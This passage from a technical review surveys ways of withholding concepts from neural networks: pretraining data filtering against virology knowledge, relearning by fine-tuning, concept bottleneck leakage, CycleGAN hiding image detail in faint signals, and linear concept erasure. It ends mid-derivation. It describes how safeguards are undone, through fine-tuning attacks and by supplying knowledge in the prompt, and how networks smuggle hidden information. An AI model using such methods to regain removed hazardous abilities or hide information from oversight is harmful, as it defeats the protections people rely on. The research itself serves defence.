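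Circuit breaking scored about as well as filtering on these tests, but filtering held up better under further training. When the team fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary encyclopaedia text, circuit breaking rapidly became ineffective, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. Encyclopaedia articles are a poor source of expert virology, so the recovered answers must have come mostly from knowledge that circuit breaking had hidden rather than removed. The team also fine-tuned the models directly on biology papers related to the test. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps of such training, and often much sooner. The filtered models resisted it for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens.

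Even with the strictest filter, a model that was merely familiar with biology could answer some questions about it. In one experiment, the researchers added documents full of *false* biology to the training data, expecting them to make the true facts harder to learn, but further training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores. False statements can't teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that the documents familiarised the models with biological language and made it easier to guess. Feng and colleagues had seen something similar with their invented authors.

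It is also debatable how large an obstacle 300 million tokens would be. In the conference version, published the following year, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) concede that this isn't much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run a hundred training steps could cheaply run thousands. They expect obtaining the text to be harder. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce, and actually dangerous material would require scarcer expertise.

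### Knowledge that arrives in the prompt

The study's own results show that Casper's claim in a University of Oxford press release (2025) was too strong. Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with a particular paper's summary, but not without it. The filtered models did badly on the questions alone and well when the prompt included the summary.

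Filtering had removed the facts, but the filtered models could still read a technical passage and use it to answer a question. A model that can search the web can therefore find the missing knowledge, and no change to its training data can prevent this. Circuit breaking did stop models from using such passages, because it disrupts their processing of biological text from any source. A model with both treatments resisted more kinds of attack than a model with either one, but no combination withstood fine-tuning on biology followed by questions with the summary supplied.

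Filtering has also worked less well against undesirable behaviour than against facts. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a fact about a virus is precise and comes from few documents, whereas a model doesn't need any particular document to be rude or comply with a harmful request. This is only a conjecture, but it is consistent with the number experiments, in which a disposition passed through data even after every mention of it had been removed.

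### Removing words instead of documents

Deleting whole documents is a crude way to withhold a subject. It can remove a long article about farming because of one paragraph on vaccines, or miss a single medical sentence in a travel guide. A model can learn even from such fragments. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some basic French because a few of those documents contained snippets of it. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens.

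Rathi and Radford tried to withhold medicine while preserving biology, the subject closest to it, because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. Whether a word is medical often depends on its context, as with "virus" in an article about computer security. To get labelled examples, they used the internal features of an existing language model, which separate many kinds of medical content, and extended each label to neighbouring words so that all of "insert the catheter" counted as medical. They then used these labels to train a token classifier that takes less compute to run. On new web text, it reached an F1 score of 0.894, where F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A classifier for whole documents reached 0.941, so documents were easier to classify. But filtering tokens preserved more harmless text. When they varied the strictness of both filters in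 models with 521 million parameters, filtering tokens did less damage to biology for any given damage to medicine.

One study compared two ways of withholding medical words from a model. In the first, the model still reads the words, but training ignores its predictions of them. Some information gets through because the words still serve as context for predicting other text, so training can shape how the model responds to them. In the second, training ignores the same predictions, and a blank marker replaces the words so that the model never reads them.

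Across models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, both document and token filtering became more effective with size. Rathi and Radford estimated how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models. It would need about 30 times less than the document-filtered model, and over 7,000 times less than the token-filtered model, which was trained with medical words blanked out. The models they trained spanned only about a hundredfold range of computation, so the 7,000-fold figure appears to depend on extending the trend below the smallest of them. That figure also measures the prediction of medical words, which the filter directly interferes with. Exam questions are a more independent test. On two sets of medical questions, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance, and their free answers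 included the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

A linear probe could still distinguish medical from non-medical tokens in the filtered models' activations. It did only slightly worse than in an unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models grew. By the usual test, then, the concept of medicine was decodable in models that had seen hardly any medical text. Rathi and Radford think the probe was detecting unfamiliarity, since medical words are the ones that training left out. To check, they trained probes to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease, two subjects that should be equally unfamiliar, and here the filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one. The filter had removed the distinctions within medicine but left the distinction between medical and other text. That remaining distinction can be useful when training models to decline medical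 questions, which the model with blanked-out words learned to do more readily than the unfiltered model.

They also measured relearning by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. For comparison, they used RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a trained model's activations on the unwanted topic towards a random direction. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed about 1.5 times as many tokens to relearn as the RMU model, and the model with blanked-out words needed about 13 times as many. Document filtering had a much smaller lead over unlearning here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where it was more than tenfold. The two teams used different unlearning methods, subjects and measures of recovery, so the results don't directly conflict.

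All these results depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of them, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate. It removes more useful text, but a large enough model can still learn the useful subjects from what remains. However, this ability to learn from less text could also allow still larger models to learn medicine from the few passages a filter misses. This concern partly motivates gradient routing, which its supporters hope can tolerate imperfect labels.

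### Zero information and fast learning

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that even a filter that made no errors would not guarantee slow relearning.

In their setting, S is a set of safe training data and H a set of harmful data, drawn independently of each other. A complete filter deletes all of H. Training starts from initial parameters and uses random choices that are also independent of H, and it produces the final parameters Θ. The theorem states that

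I(H;Θ) = 0, and I(H;T(Θ)) = 0

for every fixed, invertible transformation T of the parameters, while nothing in these equations determines how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters.

The first part follows from the data-processing inequality. Training computes Θ from S, the initial parameters and the random choices. Together these carry no information about H, so neither does Θ. The second part holds because T is a fixed computation on Θ, so it can't add information about H. But T can change how the model learns. In many networks, a change to the parameters can leave every output exactly the same but alter the derivatives that gradient descent uses. Two models can therefore give identical answers and contain equally little information about H, but relearn at different speeds.

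Models whose outputs contain no information about a concept can still differ in how quickly they relearn it. In a very small example, the input x is +1 or −1, the output is abx, where a and b are the model's parameters, and the harmful skill is to output x itself. If a = 0, the output is always 0, whether b is 1 or 0, so it contains no information about x. Under the squared loss ½(ab − 1)², the derivative with respect to a is (ab − 1)b. When a = 0 and b = 1, this derivative is −1, so one gradient step of size 1 raises a to 1, and the model then outputs x exactly. When a and b are both 0, both derivatives are zero, so gradient descent never changes the parameters and the model never learns the skill. Rosati and colleagues conclude that zero information alone cannot guarantee that relearning takes more than one step.

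The first model learns so quickly because everything except the last connection was already in place. In a language model, ordinary chemistry, general biology and the ability to read scientific prose could speed up learning in the same way, and no filter for dangerous material would remove them all. The theorem allows this because H is one random sample of harmful documents, and I(H;Θ) measures whether the parameters depend on which documents that sample contained. The facts of virology are the same in every sample, so a model could infer much of virology from safe data while I(H;Θ) stayed at zero.

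Information can also remain in full and have almost no effect. In another of the paper's examples, a model's prediction is its single parameter θ, which starts at 0. A single harmful example has the label +1 or −1 with equal probability, and every safe example has the label 0. Suppose the harmful example comes first, 50 safe ones follow, and each gradient step moves θ a tenth of the way to the current label. After the harmful example θ is ±0.1, and each safe example then shrinks it by a tenth, leaving about ±0.0005. The sign of θ still matches the harmful label, so the parameter retains the full bit of information. But the model's loss on the harmful example is about 0.4995, against 0.5 for a model that never saw it. The two models would take almost equally long to learn the label, so slow relearning doesn't prove that the information is gone.

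Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the *Deep Ignorance* models for a few hundred steps instead of 10,000. They found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse when they rewrote the parameters without changing what either model computed. They present this as a limit on what one can certify with information measures, and they accept that filtering can still slow relearning in practice.

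### Models that learn more slowly than ignorant ones

If a model's ignorance of a subject doesn't determine how fast it can learn it, developers might be able to make a model learn the subject more slowly than one whose training data only left it out. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried this with medicine in *DETER*. They trained models with 113 million to 1,030 million parameters on a corpus without the documents that had the most medical content, which made up 20% of the text. In the version with active suppression, they interrupted this training every 50 steps for one step on some of the removed documents, adjusting the parameters to make the model *worse* at predicting them.

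They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted unseen papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size did before fine-tuning. The table shows how many million tokens each model needed. The RMU models are document-filtered models that also received RMU after training.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
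|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030M | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

As the models grew, the cost fell slightly with document filtering alone but rose more than fivefold with suppression. At the largest size, it was about 20 times as high with suppression. Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler suppression setting and a stricter token filter at that size to keep general performance comparable, so the last row doesn't show the effect of scale alone. They also trained only one model for each setting. Suppression somewhat reduced performance on biology, though less than on medicine, and general performance changed little.

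All these amounts are small; even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's original training data. The filtered model's 0.10 million is far below the 300 million that the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood, but the two studies define recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers word by word, and much of a medical paper is standard phrasing that a model can probably pick up quickly. O'Brien and colleagues tested specific facts, which a model may still lack after it has learned to imitate medical writing. Their models were also nearly seven times larger and had been trained on far more text. The filtered model's fast relearning therefore doesn't refute the *Deep Ignorance* result, but it does show that calling a model "resistant to fine-tuning" means little without saying what the model had to regain.

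A side experiment shows that a model's performance before fine-tuning can overstate how thoroughly a concept has been suppressed. Training algorithms keep running averages of recent gradients to smooth their steps. In the main experiments, Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for ordinary training and for suppression. When they used one shared set in their smallest model, its loss on medical text rose by about 11 instead of 0.5, which made the suppression look much more thorough. But nearly all of the extra loss vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and relearning took about as much fine-tuning in total as with separate averages.

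The suppressed models also complicate the use of a never-taught model as the standard. Training exposed them to medical documents, if only to push them away from the contents, so their parameters depend on those documents in a way that the filtered models' parameters do not. Measured by information, the suppressed models are therefore further from ignorance than the filtered models, yet they need more fine-tuning to acquire medical knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi haven't yet examined the activations to find out whether a suppressed model contains less medical knowledge than a filtered one or organises its knowledge in a way that slows fine-tuning.

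## Passing only chosen concepts through a bottleneck

A designer can list the concepts that may pass between two parts of a system, rather than the concepts to filter out. This should block everything else, including concepts that nobody thought of, but it works only if the channel carries nothing beyond the listed concepts.

CycleGAN, a program that translates images from one style into another, is an early example of a channel that carried more information than it seemed to. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained one of its networks to turn aerial photographs into street maps and another to turn maps back into photographs, using about 1,000 images of each kind. They noticed that the second network restored details not visible in the map. For example, one photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map was plain grey there,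 but the photograph rebuilt from it had the dots in the right places.

When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast in blank-looking parts of the map, they found fine variation. They then added random noise to the maps and measured how much the rebuilt photographs changed. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, did nearly the maximum possible damage. Saving a map as a compressed JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel did little damage. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in faint, fine-grained variation, not in the visible map.

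The training loss rewarded hiding photographic detail in the maps. One part of the loss penalised maps that a third network could distinguish from real ones, and another penalised differences between the original photograph and the one rebuilt from the map. Maps don't record roof colours or the positions of trees, so many photographs correspond to the same map, and an ordinary map doesn't contain enough information to rebuild the original. Adding the missing information as detail too faint for a person to see kept both penalties low. Training also adjusted the two translating networks together, so the second became more sensitive to the faint signals that the first produced.

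### How a concept bottleneck works

CycleGAN's designers never specified which facts a map could contain. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied models in which the designer specifies every one. A first network, g, predicts the chosen concepts from the input x, and a second network, f, predicts the label y from those predictions alone:

x → ĉ = g(x) → ŷ = f(ĉ).

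In one of their tasks, the input is a knee x-ray, the concepts are ten clinical signs such as bone spurs, and the label is the severity of arthritis. In another, the input is a photograph of a bird, the concepts are 112 attributes such as wing colour, and the label is one of 200 species.

Koh and colleagues wanted models that people could understand and correct. If the model mistakes a flaw in the x-ray for a bone spur, a radiologist can correct the bone-spur value and get a new prediction. The same design could also restrict information. In a hiring model, g could read the résumé and pass on only the applicant's qualifications and years of experience. By the data-processing inequality, f could then learn no more about gender than ĉ contained. But years of experience may be a proxy for gender, so even a perfect bottleneck might let some information about gender through, and a leaky one would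 let through more.

There are three ways to train such a model:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts, while f learns to predict the label from the correct concept values supplied by people. The developers connect the two networks afterwards.
- In sequential training, g learns in the same way and is then frozen, and f learns from g's predictions.
- In joint training, both networks learn at once. They minimise the error on the label plus λ times the error on the concepts, where the developers choose λ.

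On the x-rays, all three bottlenecks did about as well as an ordinary network. On the birds, the ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of the photographs, the jointly trained bottleneck 19.9% and the other two about 24%. Joint training can adjust the concept predictions to make the label easier to predict. This helps accuracy but also rewards putting extra information into those predictions.

### Soft scores

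The values that g passes on are usually soft concepts, which are numbers for how confident the model is that a concept is present. A hard concept is a yes or no, which developers can get by rounding the soft score to 1 or 0. Suppose a model has to distinguish two equally common species of bird that both have claws. It gives every bird of the first species a score of 0.9 for "has claws" and every bird of the second a score of 0.8. The soft scores identify the species every time, but both round to 1, so the hard concept doesn't help to tell the species apart.

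Leakage in this sense is the information that the soft concepts give about the label beyond what the hard ones give:

I(y; soft concepts | hard concepts) = H(y | hard) − H(y | soft, hard).

For the two species, the rounded score leaves one bit of uncertainty and the soft score leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) uses a related definition, I(y; ĉ | c), where c is the correct concept labels instead of the rounded scores. The two definitions give the same result for the birds above but differ when g makes mistakes. If g always gave the second species a score of 0.3, rounding would separate the species, and the soft scores would add nothing to the hard ones. The first definition would then give zero leakage, but the second would still give one bit because both species have the same correct labels.

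To estimate leakage, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the correct concepts and another to predict it from the correct concepts and the scores together. The estimate is the first classifier's average log loss minus the second's. On artificial data with a known source of leakage, the estimate mostly fell as they reduced that source. But it also depended on the kind of classifier and was sometimes negative, which true leakage cannot be. An imperfect classifier's average log loss is higher than the true remaining uncertainty about the label, so the difference between two such losses can be too high or too low.

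Both definitions concern the label y. A developer who wants to keep gender out of a hiring model would need the same measure with gender in place of y, because the scores can contain information about gender even if the model doesn't need it for its task.

### What got through

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, narrowed the x-ray bottleneck to a single concept. As a benchmark, they predicted arthritis severity from the correct value of that concept alone, with a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80 of a grade, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with the same single concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. This is close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts, so the single score carried most of the information about the knee that the models needed.

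Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent and sequential training performed much like the benchmark, since neither method trains g to help predict the label. But their sequential models had lower error than the benchmark for nine of the ten concepts and the same error for the tenth.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that sequential training can leak a good deal of information about the label, even when the concepts have nothing to do with it. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every four and five from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always no. Those values alone would allow only a guess, with 50% accuracy, but the model reached 69%.

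The extra information came from differences between the scores. A concept score depends on where the image lies relative to g's learned boundary, so it also contains some information about the image's other properties. Here, both scores followed the direction in which the images varied most, and position along that direction predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used meaningless concepts. They drew random boundaries through the space of possible images and defined each concept as lying on one side of a boundary. The task was again to tell odd from even, this time with the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. A model using the soft scores was right 83% of the time with 10 random concepts and 92% with 100, compared with 99% for a model that saw the image itself. With the hard values of the same concepts, accuracy was 73% and 78%. Rounding therefore removed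 much of the information but far from all of it. The remaining information isn't leakage by either definition, because it is in the hard values themselves. If enough concepts pass through the bottleneck, their combination can describe the input in ways that nobody intended.

The most direct test of whether an excluded concept gets through used three independent yes-or-no concepts, with the label "yes" if at least two were true. The researchers jointly trained a model with only two of the three in its bottleneck. Those two determine the label when they agree, and the third determines it when they disagree, so someone who knew only the correct values of the two would be right 75% of the time. The model's accuracy was above 90%. Its score for either permitted concept also predicted the excluded one with an AUC of about 0.75, which should have been 0.5 because the concepts were independent. Joint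 training had put information about the excluded concept into the scores for the other two because the label depended on it.

### Training the second network on correct labels

Independent training stops f from learning to use leaked information, and it takes no extra design work. Because f is trained only on correct concept values, it can't learn what the difference between 0.9 and 0.8 means. But g is the same network as in sequential training, and the experiment with odd and even digits found leaked information in such a network's scores. The information can therefore still be decoded from the scores, and f could learn to use it if it were later trained on them.

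### Rounding the scores

Hard concepts do limit how much information gets through, because k yes-or-no values can carry at most k bits. The limit is often loose. For example, the bird model passes on 112 yes-or-no values, when eight would be enough to name any of 200 species. Hard concepts block small differences in confidence, but they still let through proxies among the permitted concepts and any information in g's mistakes.

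Marton Havasi and co-authors developed this remedy in 2022, in models where f receives rounded predictions. In one version, g predicts each concept partly from those it has already predicted, so the model can still use correlations between concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) compared this version with ordinary soft bottlenecks. On artificial pictures where the permitted concepts said little about the label, this version's accuracy was about 30%, against 100% for the soft bottleneck. On bird photographs, the accuracies were 75.5% and 77.6%. Excluded information could be decoded from the activations before rounding about as well as from an ordinary bottleneck, so rounding restricts only what reaches later parts of the model.

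### Penalising extra information

Almudévar and colleagues also proposed a way to reduce the extra information in the scores themselves. Ordinary training requires the score z for a concept to contain that concept but allows it to contain other information too. They added a penalty on I(z; x | c), the information the score contains about the input beyond the correct concept value. In practice, the penalty pulls the score towards +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and the encoder adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

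The noise matters because even a tiny difference between two exact numbers can carry a full bit. Suppose two species have average scores of 3.0 and 2.8 for "has claws". The score identifies the species if there is no noise, but with this much noise it carries only about 0.007 bits of information about the species. Still, if all 112 bird attributes had the same difference and independent noise, together they would carry about half a bit.

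Almudévar and colleagues tested the method by leaving some known attributes out of the bottleneck and measuring how much the scores revealed about them beyond what the permitted concepts did. The table gives this leakage as a share of the original uncertainty about those attributes, along with label accuracy.

| Images | Leakage, ordinary bottleneck | Leakage, strong penalty | Accuracy, ordinary bottleneck | Accuracy, strong penalty |
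|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (artificial scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On MPI3D and Shapes3D, the penalty removed the measured leakage, but accuracy collapsed. The ordinary models had got nearly all their accuracy from information outside the named concepts. On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty left most of the leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is difficult to remove completely on more varied images.

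A low leakage figure can also miss the information that matters most. With a light penalty on Shapes3D, measured leakage was only 2.5%, but accuracy on the label, the shape of an object, was still 100%. The permitted concepts alone supported an accuracy of about 30%, so the rest of the information needed to identify the shape was still getting through. The leakage test did not detect it because it measured information about the colours of the floor and wall.

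The penalty reduced accuracy much less when the excluded attribute was irrelevant to the task. On Shapes3D, the ordinary bottleneck removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, which doesn't help to identify the shape. Even the light penalty reduced this to zero without lowering accuracy. So an ordinary bottleneck can let through a concept the task doesn't need, but in these artificial scenes a light penalty was enough to exclude it.

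### Opening a side channel

A side channel gives f extra activations without assigned meanings, which can openly carry information outside the named concepts. This is meant to keep that information out of the named scores, because it no longer has to pass through them. Havasi and co-authors also used this idea, and Chu and colleagues similarly suggested giving CycleGAN's map a fourth colour channel where the network could store the missing detail.

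Mahinpei and colleagues added one unlabelled score to the bottleneck in their three-concept task as a small side channel. The two labelled scores then predicted the excluded concept less well, with AUCs of about 0.69 instead of 0.75. The AUCs were still about 0.65 in a model with all three concepts labelled, so the extra score removed most of the leakage beyond that level but not the mixing that joint training produced anyway.

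They also reported that the unlabelled score did not consistently encode the missing concept, because its AUC averaged 0.4 with a spread of 0.4 between runs. But a score with an AUC near zero ranks the examples in almost exactly the reverse order, which is as informative as the right order. The unlabelled score may therefore have encoded the missing concept more often than the average suggests.

For a developer who wants to withhold a concept, the drawback of a side channel is that it lets the unnamed information reach f, even though it may keep the named scores cleaner.

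### Dividing the bottleneck into a tree

More recent bottlenecks use many concepts that nobody has labelled by hand. They rely on CLIP, a model that turns images and phrases into lists of numbers called embeddings, and gives a picture and a fitting description similar embeddings. The score for a concept is the similarity between the image's embedding and the phrase's. If embeddings have d numbers, each score is a weighted sum of the d numbers in the image's embedding. The scores for d sufficiently different phrases are therefore enough to recover that embedding up to its overall scale, whatever the phrases mean.

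Wang and Paschke (2026) try to limit this in *Concept Flow Models* by arranging the classes in a tree. The first node might separate animals from vehicles, and a later one cats from dogs. Each node has its own small set of concepts, and the prediction for a class depends on the concepts along the path to it. In an ordinary bottleneck, the concepts "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" contributed to recognising a cat, but in the tree they belonged to the vehicles.

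Their proposition concerns random concepts, which have no connection to the task. Suppose the image embeddings are linearly separable, meaning that weighted sums of their numbers can distinguish the classes. A flat bottleneck then preserves this separability with high probability once the number of random concepts is of order d. A tree with m decision nodes needs of order d random concepts per node, or of order md in total. The tree needs more because each node can use only its own concepts, whereas all the classes in a flat bottleneck share the same projections.

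The proposition gives only orders of magnitude, so it doesn't provide a safe number of concepts. In the experiments d was 512, yet a flat bottleneck with only 64 random dictionary phrases classified the ten kinds of image in CIFAR-10 with 90% accuracy. A tree with four decision nodes and the same 64 phrases reached about 75%. Guessing would give 10%, so even with the tree, a lot of information still passed through concepts that had nothing to do with the images. When Wang and Paschke gave every node as many phrases as the whole flat bottleneck had, the tree was about as accurate as the bottleneck, as the proposition predicts.

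The tree loses little accuracy when the concepts are relevant. With 60 concepts chosen for CIFAR-10, it reached 91.6%, compared with about 91% for flat bottlenecks, and used about 7 concepts per class instead of 57. The protection was much weaker on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, where the tree reached 70.8% with 400 relevant concepts and 64.9% with 400 random ones. The design also assumes that the classes fit a fixed hierarchy. The experiments measure label accuracy, so they don't test whether someone could read a particular excluded concept from the scores.

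### The case for letting information leak

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. The input then contains information about the label that the named concepts don't (I(y; x | c) > 0). A model without leakage can't use that information, so it has to be less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks few people would accept that loss for a cleaner explanation.

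He proposes instead to aim for "benign leakage", which has two conditions. The representation must have a part that carries the named concepts and a remainder, R, that carries the rest. The first condition, sufficiency, is that

I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c),

so that the remainder contains everything useful for the label that the concepts lack. The second, localisation, is that what a concept contributes to predicting the label stays in the part assigned to that concept. A person who corrects the concept then changes the prediction in the expected way.

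To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss that measures the error on the label when every concept prediction is replaced with its correct value. Because f is then given the correct concepts, the remainder is useful only for what they leave out. He proves that under certain assumptions, including localisation, minimising this term maximises I(y; R | c). He doesn't prove that training will produce localisation, but he expects it to because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reusing the supplied values is simpler than storing the same concepts again elsewhere.

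Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 named concepts and a side channel of 500 unlabelled activations. The leaky model identified 73.3% of the birds, against 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck without the side channel, and it predicted the named concepts almost as well. It also responded properly when someone corrected those concepts. On average, 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were the same in the leaky model and the bottleneck. Two copies of the bottleneck trained from different random starting points shared 4.45. Without the extra loss term, the leaky model shared only 2 with the bottleneck.

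This is good evidence that leakage need not stop people from correcting a model, but Espinosa Zarlenga concedes several points. He accepts that some leaky models become almost impossible to correct when the concepts are incomplete, which fits Almudévar and colleagues' finding that correcting several concepts can even increase the error of an ordinary bottleneck. He also accepts that a person looking at the concepts can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, though he points out that an incomplete list also leaves a non-leaky model only partly explained. He considers the worry that leaked information could lead to unfair or privacy-violating predictions legitimate, and replies only that neural networks in general have this problem.

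That last concession is decisive for a developer who wants to withhold a concept. The leaky bird model gained its 26 percentage points from information outside the 22 named concepts, and nothing in its design limits what that information may be. Amazon's hiring tool learned from past decisions that favoured men, so gender would have helped to predict those decisions even for applicants with equal qualifications. A remainder that met the first condition, sufficiency, would therefore have to carry whatever gender adds to the prediction. "Benign" here means only harmless to accuracy and to corrections by people, so a benign remainder could still carry a concept the developer wants to withhold. A developer who wanted the accuracy of the side channel without gender would have to remove gender directly from the channel's 500 activations.

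## Erasing a concept from what a linear classifier can read

Developers can also remove a concept by editing a network's activations while it runs, without changing its parameters. Researchers call this concept erasure. Most of their work has aimed only to make the concept unreadable to linear classifiers, which make predictions from a weighted sum of the activations. For these classifiers, there is an exact condition for a concept to be unreadable, and a formula for the smallest edit that achieves it.

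### Why linear classifiers matter

Many concepts seem to lie along directions in a network's activations, as race did in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. Moving the activations along such a direction makes the concept more or less present, and a weighted sum of the activations measures how far along the direction they lie. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), which uses linear erasure to study political content in language models, calls this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. The hypothesis has partial exceptions. For example, linear probes could read Othello-GPT's board well only after Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs by player instead of by colour.

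Linear classifiers also matter because the neurons in a network process their input in much the same way, by computing weighted sums. If an edit gave every possible weighted sum the same average for men as for women, the next layer could still detect gender, but the edit would remove the easiest way of doing so.

### Deleting one direction at a time

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced an early method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then removes the component of the activations along the direction defined by the classifier's weights. That classifier now gives every input the same output. A newly trained classifier can often still predict the concept from other directions, so INLP repeats the process until new classifiers do no better than chance.

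This can destroy a lot of unrelated information. Suppose a network has two activations,

x₁ = z + e and x₂ = e,

where z is the concept, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and e is unrelated and has mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear predictor of the concept is x₁ − x₂, which equals z exactly. Deleting that direction replaces both activations with their average, z/2 + e. The second activation had nothing to do with the concept before, and now it contains some of it. A second round deletes the average too, which leaves (0, 0), and e is gone along with z.

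INLP often needs many rounds in real networks, and even then a linear classifier may still be able to read the concept. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which examined how five language models represent correctness, probes still had AUCs of 0.58 to 0.75 after 32 rounds. RLACE, a later method that trains a linear classifier and a projection against each other, brought the AUC to about 0.5 in all five models. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested a single projection that deletes the direction between the average activations of two groups. It found that this projection could hide gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and that it disturbed other information less than INLP did.

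Kumar, Tan and Sharma's *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) attributes much of the damage to the use of trained probes. It considers a case that should be easy, in which some activations encode only the concept and predict it perfectly, while others encode only the network's task. Training tends to favour a classifier with a large margin, which is the distance between its boundary and the nearest examples. If concept and task are correlated among those examples, putting some weight on the task activations increases the margin. The probe's direction then tilts towards the task, even though this doesn't make the probe more accurate. Deleting that direction mixes the two kinds of information, and enough further deletions can remove both.

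To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so it was no help in predicting the label. They then applied INLP while keeping the classifiers fixed. A good removal method would not have affected their accuracy. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words like "never" and "nothing". Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP, the method eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

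Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. In an artificial task, a classifier had to detect number words, and the concept to be removed was sentence length. By the time INLP had begun to reduce the classifier's accuracy, it had also made the classifier rely more on sentence length, and a change in length now shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial training, which reduced but didn't eliminate one classifier's reliance on negation and made no significant difference on the tweets.

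These results weaken the evidence from the amnesic probing experiments of Elazar and colleagues, which used INLP to remove concepts. If INLP also damages classifiers that never used the concept, the damage alone isn't good evidence that a model used it.

### The smallest edit that hides the concept

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a method that needs no probe. It rests on a theorem that three statements about a concept and a set of activations are equivalent:

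- no linear classifier predicts the concept with a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, such as the log loss used in logistic regression;
- the activations have the same average in every group, for example among women and among men;
- every activation has zero covariance with the concept.

The second and third statements are equivalent. If the loss is convex, replacing each example's score from a linear classifier with the average score for its group can't raise the average loss. When the groups have the same average activations, they also have the same average score, so this replacement gives every example the same score. A linear classifier therefore can't do better than a constant guess.

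The converse follows from a derivative. Code the concept z as 1 or 0, and let p be the share of cases in which it is 1. The best constant guess gives every case the probability p. If logistic regression now gives activation xᵢ a small weight, the average loss changes at the rate

E[(p − z)xᵢ] = −Cov(xᵢ, z).

So if the covariance isn't zero, some small weight lowers the loss and a linear classifier beats the constant guess.

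Many edits make the covariance zero, including one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE is the linear edit that does so with the smallest mean squared change. Suppose the activations x have mean zero. Let V be their covariance matrix and S the column of their covariances with the concept, and let a prime denote a transpose. Define

u = S′V⁻¹x,

which is the best linear predictor of the concept, up to scale. For any weights w, the covariance of the weighted sum w′x with u is w′VV⁻¹S = w′S, which is also its covariance with the concept. A weighted sum is therefore uncorrelated with the concept exactly when it is uncorrelated with u. This is useful because u can be computed from the activations alone, so the edit doesn't need to know whether a new applicant is a man or a woman.

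The smallest change that makes an activation uncorrelated with u is to subtract the part of it that u predicts, which is Cov(xᵢ, u)/Var(u) times u. Together, the covariances of the activations with u are just S, and the variance of u is S′V⁻¹S. The edited activations are therefore

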